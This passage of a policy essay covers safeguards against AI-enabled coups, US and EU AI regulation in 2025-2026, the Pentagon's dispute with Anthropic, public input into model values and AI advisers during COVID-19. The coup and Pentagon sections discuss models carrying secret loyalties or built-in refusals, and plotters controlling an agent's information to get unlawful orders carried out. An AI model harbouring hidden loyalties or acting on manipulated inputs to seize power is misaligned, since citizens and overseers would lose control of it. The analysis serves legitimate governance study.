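Joint audits would let rival parties confirm that the limits are in place. Shulman compares this with US election supervision, in which both parties take part. No party may hold more than three of the Federal Election Commission's six seats, and the commission needs four votes to act. But Donald Trump removed a Democratic commissioner in early 2025, and by May other departures had left the commission with too few members to make decisions. An audit body for security AI would need protection from the president whose machines it inspected, and a way to fill vacancies.

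Courts would have to rule much faster than they do now. Eungi Hong, a judge, notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the Constitutional Court took 111 days over Yoon's case, compared with 63 and 91 days for two earlier presidents, and credits the court with balancing speed and fairness. To be useful on the night Yoon declared martial law, a ruling would have had to come within about two and a half hours. Judges on permanent duty could manage that if the machines had to wait for their approval before entering a parliament, a court or an election office. This wait would seldom hinder an army in repelling an invasion, since that seldom requires removing lawmakers.

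Shulman also suggests holding elections more often if technological change becomes ten or a hundred times faster, so that no government stays in office through an entire transformation. Wiblin notes that this would probably require a constitutional amendment in the United States, whereas the British Parliament can call an early election by a simple majority. Frequent elections would make it harder for a government to entrench itself gradually, but they are little use once a coup has begun. Yoon's decree, for example, banned party activity within about an hour of his speech.

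### Machines that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should refuse illegal orders and be loyal to their principals only within the law. They call agents that would break the law for a principal "AI henchmen". Developers need not translate every statute into code, because current systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal language. The proposal would also place legal duties directly on the agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

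Such agents would have refused the most clearly illegal of Yoon's orders. The constitution gives the Assembly the right to end martial law, and its members are immune from arrest under martial law unless they are caught committing a crime. No plausible reading of the law lets soldiers drag them out before a vote. An agent could also have checked whether the ministers had countersigned the declaration.

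Other questions, such as whether there was a real emergency, would have been harder for a law-following agent to answer at 10:27 p.m. Martial law requires a war or a comparable emergency, and the special forces heard that evening that the situation with North Korea was serious. An agent that accepted this might have deployed as ordered. If it had its own access to intelligence reports, it could have seen that the North Korean army had not moved. Plotters could therefore get a law-following agent to carry out unlawful orders by controlling what information it receives.

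Law-following agents would also enforce bad laws. In 1933, the German parliament gave Adolf Hitler the power to legislate alone, in a vote that formally followed the constitution, though many opposition members were under arrest or in hiding. And people have sometimes done good by exceeding their authority. On November 9, 1989, Harald Jäger, an officer at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a crowd without orders. An automated guard designed to follow East German law might have kept it shut. In a democracy with working courts, however, law-following agents are much safer than agents that follow only the president.

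### When every branch claims to be lawful

A few weeks after martial law was declared, South Koreans disagreed about who was lawfully in charge. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had become acting president after Yoon's impeachment. The Constitutional Court, which would decide Yoon's case, had three of its nine seats empty, and Han would not appoint the judges the Assembly had chosen. On December 27, 192 members voted to impeach Han too. The Assembly's speaker held that a simple majority was enough to impeach a prime minister. Yoon's party said that impeaching an acting president needed 200 votes, the same as impeaching a president.

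Han stepped aside anyway, and the finance minister took over. The court ruled 87 days later. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, it held that a simple majority had been enough, though two judges thought the acting president should be treated like a president. The court rejected the impeachment on other grounds, and Han returned to office.

If Han had refused to leave office, each of the obvious rules for whom an automated army should obey would have caused problems. An army that obeyed the president would have had to determine who the president was, which was the point in dispute. If it obeyed the Assembly, a bare majority of lawmakers could have used it to remove anyone. If it obeyed the Constitutional Court, it might have had to wait months for a ruling from judges whose own appointments were part of the dispute. Shulman mentions similar crises in Latin America, where the army ended up picking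 a side. An AI system with the same power would have to settle such constitutional disputes itself.

A better rule would forbid the systems to use force for one branch against another during a dispute between them. They would still guard the border and deal with ordinary crime. The rule would also have to require them to let lawmakers, judges and election officials reach their workplaces. If machines had been guarding the Assembly's gates and had simply frozen at midnight on December 3, the gates would have stayed closed.

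Even this rule would leave gaps. On January 3, 2025, the guards at Yoon's residence thought they were protecting a president, and the investigators thought they were executing a valid warrant, though Yoon's lawyers disputed their authority. People on both sides held back, and nobody fired. Machines following conflicting readings of the law might not have held back.

One advantage of machines is that rival parties can test them on such cases in advance. Shulman proposes that the parties jointly explore how different principles would play out in a constitutional crisis, then approve one set by a large majority. They could test the machines on the Han dispute thousands of times with different facts, which no army can do with its soldiers. The parties would still have to agree on the right answer in each case.

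### What inspectors could find, and whether they could get in

Solved interpretability would help most against hidden loyalties. Inspectors could look inside the model for a secret instruction from the executive instead of relying on tests to reveal it. They would have to inspect the copy that runs the drones and check it again after every update, because finding no secret instruction in a laboratory model would not show that a different model in the field had none.

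Inspection would do much less against the other two routes. A president who openly installs personally loyal systems leaves inspectors nothing to uncover, and a company that keeps its strongest model to itself may have an honest model that helps its owners plan a coup. Companies can limit what they sell to armies, and the US government and Anthropic have fought over such limits on military use of Anthropic's model Claude. But a supplier's refusal protects the public only if the government cannot turn to a more willing supplier.

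Who does the inspecting also matters. Yoon sent soldiers to the election commission to examine its computers for signs of fraud. They took the phones of staff on duty and recorded the systems without a warrant. When one side inspects by force, the other side has no reason to believe the result. In a joint audit, experts from both parties would have inspected the computers together, and a judge would have settled disputes about access.

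Governments keep the details of their weapons secret for good reasons, so the opposition's inspectors would need security clearance. Guards could still turn them away, even if they had a legal right to enter. Investigators had a warrant for Yoon on January 3, but his guards blocked them. They got past twelve days later because most of the guards had changed their minds. At a military data centre guarded by AI, inspectors' access would depend on the guards' original instructions.

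## What governments did about AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Democracies more often fail by doing little about what a large majority wants than by coup. Carl Shulman expects voters who want a share of the machine economy to get one. So far they have had little reason to demand it, but they have demanded rules for AI companies. The response in 2025 and 2026 is an early test of whether elected governments act on what voters want from AI. The test is easy in one respect, because most people still had jobs, paid taxes and could vote their leaders out.

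### What Americans wanted

In a spring 2025 survey of US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried that it would go too far. In an exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

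These majorities are large, but the questions are vague. Someone who wants "rules" may be thinking of fake images, dangerous models or a nearby data centre, and a legislator can act on one of these and ignore the others. Voters also did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). When people vote on other issues, such as grocery prices, a politician can often disappoint a majority on AI without losing many votes.

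### The attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal rules to replace them. Republican governors joined Democrats in objecting, and on July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

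President Donald Trump then acted without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still had to obey the laws unless a court blocked them.

One reasonable argument for a single national rule is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a large state with strict rules can in effect set them for people who never voted there. California and New York both passed laws on the most advanced models, and Illinois legislators took up their own bill, SB 315. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI investors and executives, supports candidates who oppose a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple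 GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. But the 2025 ban would have removed the state rules without creating a national one, which is hard to reconcile with what people told Gallup.

The US system makes it difficult to pass any law. That difficulty protected the states in this case, and it also helps explain why Congress had passed no general law on AI safety.

### What the new rules require

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The legislature had passed a stricter bill by Wiener, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry opposed it.

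| Measure | What it asks of companies | Who pressed for it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents; employees who raise the alarm get legal protection | Wiener, AI safety groups, Anthropic | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
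| California SB 813 | Developers could seek certification from private bodies approved by the state | State senator Jerry McNerney and Fathom, a non-profit | Not in force |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors would register with the state, and people could report misconduct by them | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Not in force |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The Trump administration and six technology companies | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
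| EU duties for high-risk AI | Risk checks, records and human oversight in areas such as hiring and policing | European Commission and Parliament | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety plan. A single fine is therefore less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any of these companies. The law does not say how safe the plan has to make the model, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it.

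New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a repeated violation from $30 million to $3 million. Both states enacted a law, but in each, the governor removed or blocked the strictest requirements after companies objected to them.

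SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with who checks the companies. This would matter even more if researchers solved interpretability, since the public would depend on inspectors to report honestly what they found. The original SB 813 would have rewarded companies for accepting inspection by giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. But if companies could choose and pay their own certifiers, the certifiers would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with mortgage securities before 2008. AB 1405's register would at least let the public see who the auditors were.

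### A voluntary accord and a European delay

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed months of public anger about data centres and a series of hacks involving AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. No court can enforce the Accord, so a company that broke its promise by dismissing its outside auditor would not be fined. California, by contrast, can fine a company that breaks its safety plan.

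The Accord covers some things the state laws leave out, including a role for outside auditors. Its signatories may also feel some pressure to keep a public promise to a president while he is paying attention. But they can abandon the Accord when complying becomes expensive, which is when the public would most need them to comply.

The European Union passed a binding AI Act in 2024, then postponed a central part of it. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Dozens of large European companies, including Airbus, had also asked for a two-year pause.

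Both explanations are probably true. Companies cannot easily prove that they meet standards that have not been written, so the delay partly reflects a shortage of people who can write them. The EU did not repeal the duties, and the amending law also banned AI-generated intimate images made without consent. Still, Europeans who wanted protection from unfair hiring software had to wait longer for it, although their legislators had already voted for it. AI systems that could reliably draft and test technical standards would shorten such delays, provided officials could check the work.

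### Money and the elections of November 2026

Two rival networks spent at least $117 million on the 2026 elections, according to figures in NDTV Profit. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter rules. One of its committees, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Voters who wanted regulation therefore had well-funded allies, but those allies relied heavily on money from an AI company with its own views on what the rules should be.

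The networks clashed most directly in June, when Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost, so the race is poor evidence that the side with more money wins. Legislators elsewhere may still have learned that writing an AI law can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

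In November, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and had little record on AI, which makes its results less impressive. Public First's winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

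The Intercept found that the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to HR NEWS. They concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many know little about the candidates. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future considered primary spending more effective for making candidates known and shaping their approach to AI. If Leading the Future is right, money has the most influence in primaries, when the fewest voters are paying attention.

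Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, describe the Democratic victories in the midterm elections as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Successful candidates in Texas and Ohio had campaigned on unease about data centres. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race. But a president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters had many other complaints. The results show that candidates could oppose the industry and still win, but not how many votes they gained by doing so.

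The new House majority can summon executives and block attempts to override state laws. It can pass a law of its own only if the Senate agrees and either Trump signs it or two-thirds of both chambers vote for it over his veto. The voters in the exit poll can therefore get the election result they want and still see no new rules for years.

### Whose wishes American governments follow

Political scientists have tried to measure how often such wishes become policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, meaning those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed each change, and checked whether the government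 adopted it within four years.

The wishes of average citizens predicted policy fairly well on their own, but not when Gilens and Page added affluent people and interest groups to the same statistical model. With each influence measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people favoured, and 45 percent of those that four-fifths favoured.

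Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) showed that newspapers overstated this finding when they called the United States an oligarchy. Even with the affluent and interest groups combined, the model explained only 7.4 percent of the variation in outcomes. Affluent and average citizens also tend to want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate statistically. Using simulations, Bashir found that this type of model can greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens.

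*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, looked for policy questions on which the middle and the rich disagreed. Majorities of both groups were on the same side of 1,594 questions, or about 90 percent. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. That gap, about 98 wins to 87, is too small to rule out chance. The poor did much worse. The government adopted only about 19 percent of the changes that they alone supported.

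Gilens and Page could fairly reply that getting the policy you want is different from influencing it. A government that listened only to the rich would still give the middle class what it wanted whenever the two agreed, a result Gilens and Page had described as democracy by coincidence. The reanalyses are better evidence against the claim that the rich usually beat the middle class than for the claim that politicians listen to the middle class.

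Gilens and Page found that even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. At that rate, a popular AI safety law would be more likely to fail than pass within four years, whether or not AI companies opposed it. The lack of a federal law is therefore weak evidence that the industry has captured Congress.

The research is mildly discouraging for Shulman's prediction but leaves the main question open. On the 185 questions where the rich and middle-income people disagreed, their support differed by only about 11 percentage points on average. None of those disputes resembled a vote on whether to take most of the machine economy's income away from its owners. Both sides would care about that far more than anyone now cares about SB 53.

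### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also impose limits on governments. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these limits led to a lawsuit.

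In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

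On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security by designating the company a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide it without the limits.

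Two days later, Amodei gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI is too unreliable to choose and attack targets on its own, though he also wanted proper oversight of such weapons. He objected to surveillance because the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that the practice was legal only because the law had not caught up.

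On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

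### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the government had relied on two different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, but neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

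The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. He held that the company's motives did not matter under this second statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

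The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

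Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model after delivery, whereas Judge Katsas was concerned with what the company builds in before delivery. Solved interpretability would help with Katsas's concern, because the department's inspectors could look for hidden refusals before relying on a model. It would not settle the dispute over Anthropic's two limits, which the company had stated openly from the start.

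### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, filed a brief on the government's side in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If a commander under attack needed a company's permission, the company would have power over the army that voters had not given it.

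Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond these usage limits. The limits were purely contractual, since the company could not see or block what the department asked Claude. Anthropic's veto was therefore weaker than Hegseth suggested, though a future company could build its limits into the model and make them much harder to remove.

One argument for letting companies refuse government demands is that officials can turn the state's power on the people who elected them. After Yoon Suk Yeol, as president of South Korea, ordered soldiers into parliament, it is hard to argue that a supplier should always provide whatever the executive considers lawful. Refusal also draws public attention to what governments are doing. People learned about the US government's purchases of personal data partly because Amodei would not help analyse the data. The government's response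 went well beyond changing supplier. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes other US companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

But a company's refusal is a weak protection. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. A company can also reverse its decision, or refuse for reasons most citizens would reject.

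Both arguments are weaker if "elected officials" means only the president and the people he appoints. Congress is elected too, and it could decide whether agencies may buy Americans' location records and whether a weapon may choose its own targets. A law would give the Pentagon a rule made by accountable people, and Anthropic would no longer need to write its own. The dispute became so bitter partly because Congress had left these questions open. "All lawful uses" is a weak safeguard where no law applies, and a model designed to refuse only illegal orders would have helped with the surveillance.

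Solving alignment would remove much of Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen his objection to surveillance, since the reports on citizens would be more complete and accurate.

### Who writes the values of an aligned model

Besides setting limits in contracts, developers train models to behave in certain ways, so they have to decide what a model should refuse, how it should handle disputed topics and whose instructions should take priority. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a long document written by its staff that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. It applies to the general models that the public uses, and Anthropic acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

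Assuming that alignment is solved leaves open which norms AI systems should follow. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of making a system follow norms from the problem of choosing them. Training a system on written principles works the same way whether a company takes them from philosophers, the public or its own lawyers, so the training doesn't settle which principles to use. Engineers often treat this training, or training on people's ratings of answers, as a way to settle both problems, though.

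The usual argument for asking the public about a model's norms is that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove who is right. A company that cannot show its norms are correct needs some other justification for imposing them on its users, and a fair vote might provide one. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument is promising, but it requires showing that a model's norms can coerce its users and that a vote would make the coercion legitimate, even for people who lose the vote and still have to live with the model. Users who can easily switch to another model are hardly coerced, which is one reason Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against monopoly.

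Another argument, based on Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, is that large groups judge better than small ones. Suppose each voter has a 55 percent chance of choosing the better of two options and decides independently of the others. A majority of 101 voters will be right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if each voter has only a 45 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be right about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further. People who read the same news also do not decide independently. The theorem assumes that one option really is better, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can know which values are right. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgement and public participation may be needed.

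*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and communities choose the aims of their own AI systems, under many legitimate centres of oversight, instead of having a single decision settle those aims for everyone. This suits an AI tutor or health coach, whose advice mostly affects the person who asked for it, but it does much less for people affected by someone else's system. A citizen under surveillance does not choose the values of the model that reads her records, and the Pentagon was already asking for a model that followed the Pentagon's aims.

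### Trials of public input

Developers have tried asking the public what rules AI should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes a trial that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the rules that won broad agreement across groups with different opinions into principles. They then trained one model on these principles and another on principles that Anthropic had written.

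The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas, but the public's set put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's set performed about as well in language and mathematics as the model trained on the other set, and it showed less bias across nine social categories, including age and disability.

The trial's method worked by leaving out statements that divided participants, such as those about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual freedom. That is sensible for a customer-service chatbot, but it would not help decide how far the police may use AI to watch a protest, since people disagree about that and someone still has to decide. All the participants lived in the United States, while people in many countries use the models.

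OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave in difficult cases, compared their answers with its own rules, and changed some of them. In both trials, each company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from its trial to Claude 3's constitution, but it was not obliged to.

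Public input of this kind is more like market research than an election, because companies don't have to act on it. To make it binding, a legislature would have to require companies to adopt the result and give someone the power to check that they did. Interpretability would make checking easier. But a requirement that covered only public chatbots would leave out the models in the Pentagon's classified systems, whose values matter most to people who can't choose another product.

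## Honest AI advisers and the COVID-19 pandemic

Elected governments might serve people better if leaders, officials and voters had advice they could trust. Carl Shulman makes his strongest case for this in the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that honest AI advisers, meaning systems whose truthfulness people can check, could have prevented most of the damage of COVID-19.

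His example runs from the years before the pandemic to the vaccination campaign, and things went wrong at each stage for different reasons. Sometimes the people in charge did not know what was happening or what would work, which good advice can fix. At other times they knew but had reasons to do nothing. In those cases, advice helps only if it also changes what they stand to gain or lose.

### From prevention to vaccination

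Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If a pandemic that costly has a 2 percent chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $200 billion a year, which would justify spending tens of billions on prevention. Governments spent far less, although they had plenty of warning. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a simulated flu from China killed 586,000 Americans. It showed that agencies were short of money and unsure who was in charge. The officials already knew they were unprepared, though an AI adviser could have worked out which precautions were worth funding.

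Doctors in Wuhan noticed the new disease in December 2019. On January 3 the police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China had built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, but local health officials told hospitals to report to them first. Shulman expects AI to help both national leaders and local officials. National leaders would have systems that pieced together the truth from scattered reports and forecast how badly an epidemic could hurt the party. A local official who raised the alarm could say that he had followed the AI's advice.

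That defence protects the official only if his superiors accept it. They also delayed warning the public. According to the Associated Press, China's health minister privately told provincial officials on January 14 that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, but the public didn't hear until January 20 that the virus was spreading between people.

The failed American test fits Shulman's argument better. In early February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent laboratories test kits that often did not work. Shulman says the CDC stopped others from testing, but the main obstacle was a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule that required laboratories to get emergency authorisation before using their own tests. The FDA relaxed the rule on February 29. By then researchers in Seattle had tested swabs from a flu study without permission and found that the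 virus was already spreading there. An AI adviser could have told the president which laboratories were ready and which rule to change, and the president had nothing to gain from the delay.

Moderna had designed its COVID-19 vaccine by January 13, 2020, and testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year. Shulman thinks the US government should have spent at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, its programme to produce vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. He also thinks European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 to $100 for every dollar they saved.

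Economists were making similar arguments at the time. In May 2020, Susan Athey, Michael Kremer and two colleagues wrote in the New York Times that the United States should spend $70 billion on vaccines. *Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (2021), by Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues, later estimated that enough capacity to vaccinate three billion people a year would bring worldwide benefits of over $5,800 a person, far more than any government paid for a vaccine. The calculation was available, but a minister could not easily tell whether to believe it. A minister would also have had to explain the money wasted on a vaccine that didn't work, but would have stood out less for buying too little, since most other countries did the same.

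Shulman would also have used challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them rather than waiting for natural infections. Britain began the first COVID-19 challenge study in March 2021, three months after it started vaccinating the public. An AI adviser could have predicted the delays, such as disputes over producing a suitable virus, and suggested how to avoid them. But some opponents thought it wrong to infect healthy people with a disease that doctors could not reliably treat, and an adviser could not have answered that objection with a forecast.

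By mid-2021 any American adult could get a free vaccine, but many refused. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (2023), by Jacob Wallace and colleagues, found that in Florida and Ohio, once all adults were eligible, the excess death rate was 43 percent higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Shulman thinks an AI adviser that conservatives trusted could have told them that anti-vaccine messages were killing people on their own side. That information was already public, but it came largely from people conservatives did not believe.

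### Advice that helps a leader win

Shulman expects leaders to follow good advice because it helps them stay in office, whether or not they are public-spirited. Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the November 2020 election, so if he had asked an AI adviser how to get re-elected, it would have told him how to speed up the trials.

There is evidence that controlling the virus would have helped Trump. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 US Presidential Election* (2021), Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth compared counties with more and fewer cases and estimated that he would probably have won re-election if cases had been 5 percent lower.

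But Trump had human advisers who told him something similar. The New York Times reported that in the summer of 2020 his pollster, Tony Fabrizio, showed him that more than 70 percent of people in the states his campaign was targeting supported compulsory masks indoors. His son-in-law, Jared Kushner, said that backing a mandate was an obvious decision. His chief of staff, Mark Meadows, said that Trump's base would revolt, and Trump refused to back one. An AI system with an excellent record might have settled the argument between Kushner and Meadows, though it might have agreed with Meadows.

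Politicians who speed up a policy to win re-election can also undermine it. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they would take a vaccine fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, as many came to suspect that it was being rushed for political reasons. The FDA then asked for about two months of safety data after vaccination, which ruled out approval before the election. Trump called this a political hit job. A verified adviser could have helped, because doubters could have asked it whether the vaccine was safe without relying on Trump or his opponents.

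The desire for re-election gives presidents the least reason to spend on prevention. If a pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting each year, it has about an 8 percent chance of starting during a four-year term. A president who spends money preparing for one will therefore usually have no results to show voters. An AI adviser that truthfully tells the president how to win may recommend spending the money on something else.

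### Officials who can cite the adviser

Shulman also thinks that advice can protect politicians from blame. A minister who ordered a vaccine that failed could reply that the best available estimate had supported ordering it. If everyone could see the estimate, a minister who ignored it and turned out to be wrong would look much worse.

Governments already use independent advice this way. For about a decade before 1988, members of the US Congress blocked the closure of military bases because no member wanted to lose one. Congress then let a commission draw up a list of closures that Congress had to accept or reject as a whole, and the United States closed hundreds of installations over five rounds. Members could tell their constituents that the commission had decided. But the arrangement lasted only while Congress wanted it. After the 2005 round, Congress turned down the Pentagon's requests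 for another.

In Britain, publishing scientific advice during the pandemic put pressure on the government but did not make it act quickly. On September 21, 2020, the government's scientific advisers recommended a short national lockdown, but Prime Minister Boris Johnson chose milder rules. The government published the minutes of their meeting on October 12. Keir Starmer, the opposition leader, called for the lockdown the next day, and Johnson announced one on October 31. Publication gave Starmer a strong argument, but Johnson held out for almost three weeks while infections kept rising.

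A politician could ask ten AI advisers and publish only the answer she liked best. She could also ask a narrow question, such as how to keep hospitals from filling up, and leave out the effect on schools. Requiring officials to publish every question and answer would make both harder. It would also make citing advice a less convenient excuse, since voters could see what the official had chosen to ask.

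### How voters judge results

Both mechanisms work better if voters can tell good government from bad luck. Shulman thinks the political effect could be enormous even if only 5 percent of voters took accurate assessments seriously and voted based on them.

The arithmetic supports him in close elections. Suppose 95 percent of voters split evenly between two parties, and the other 5 percent all vote for the party they expect to leave them better off. That party wins by five points, which is more than the national popular vote margin in six of the seven US presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. But the 5 percent must agree on what "better off" means and live where their votes can change the result.

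Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested how well voters reward useful spending. They matched records of disaster damage and federal spending to presidential election returns from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national conditions in each election year.

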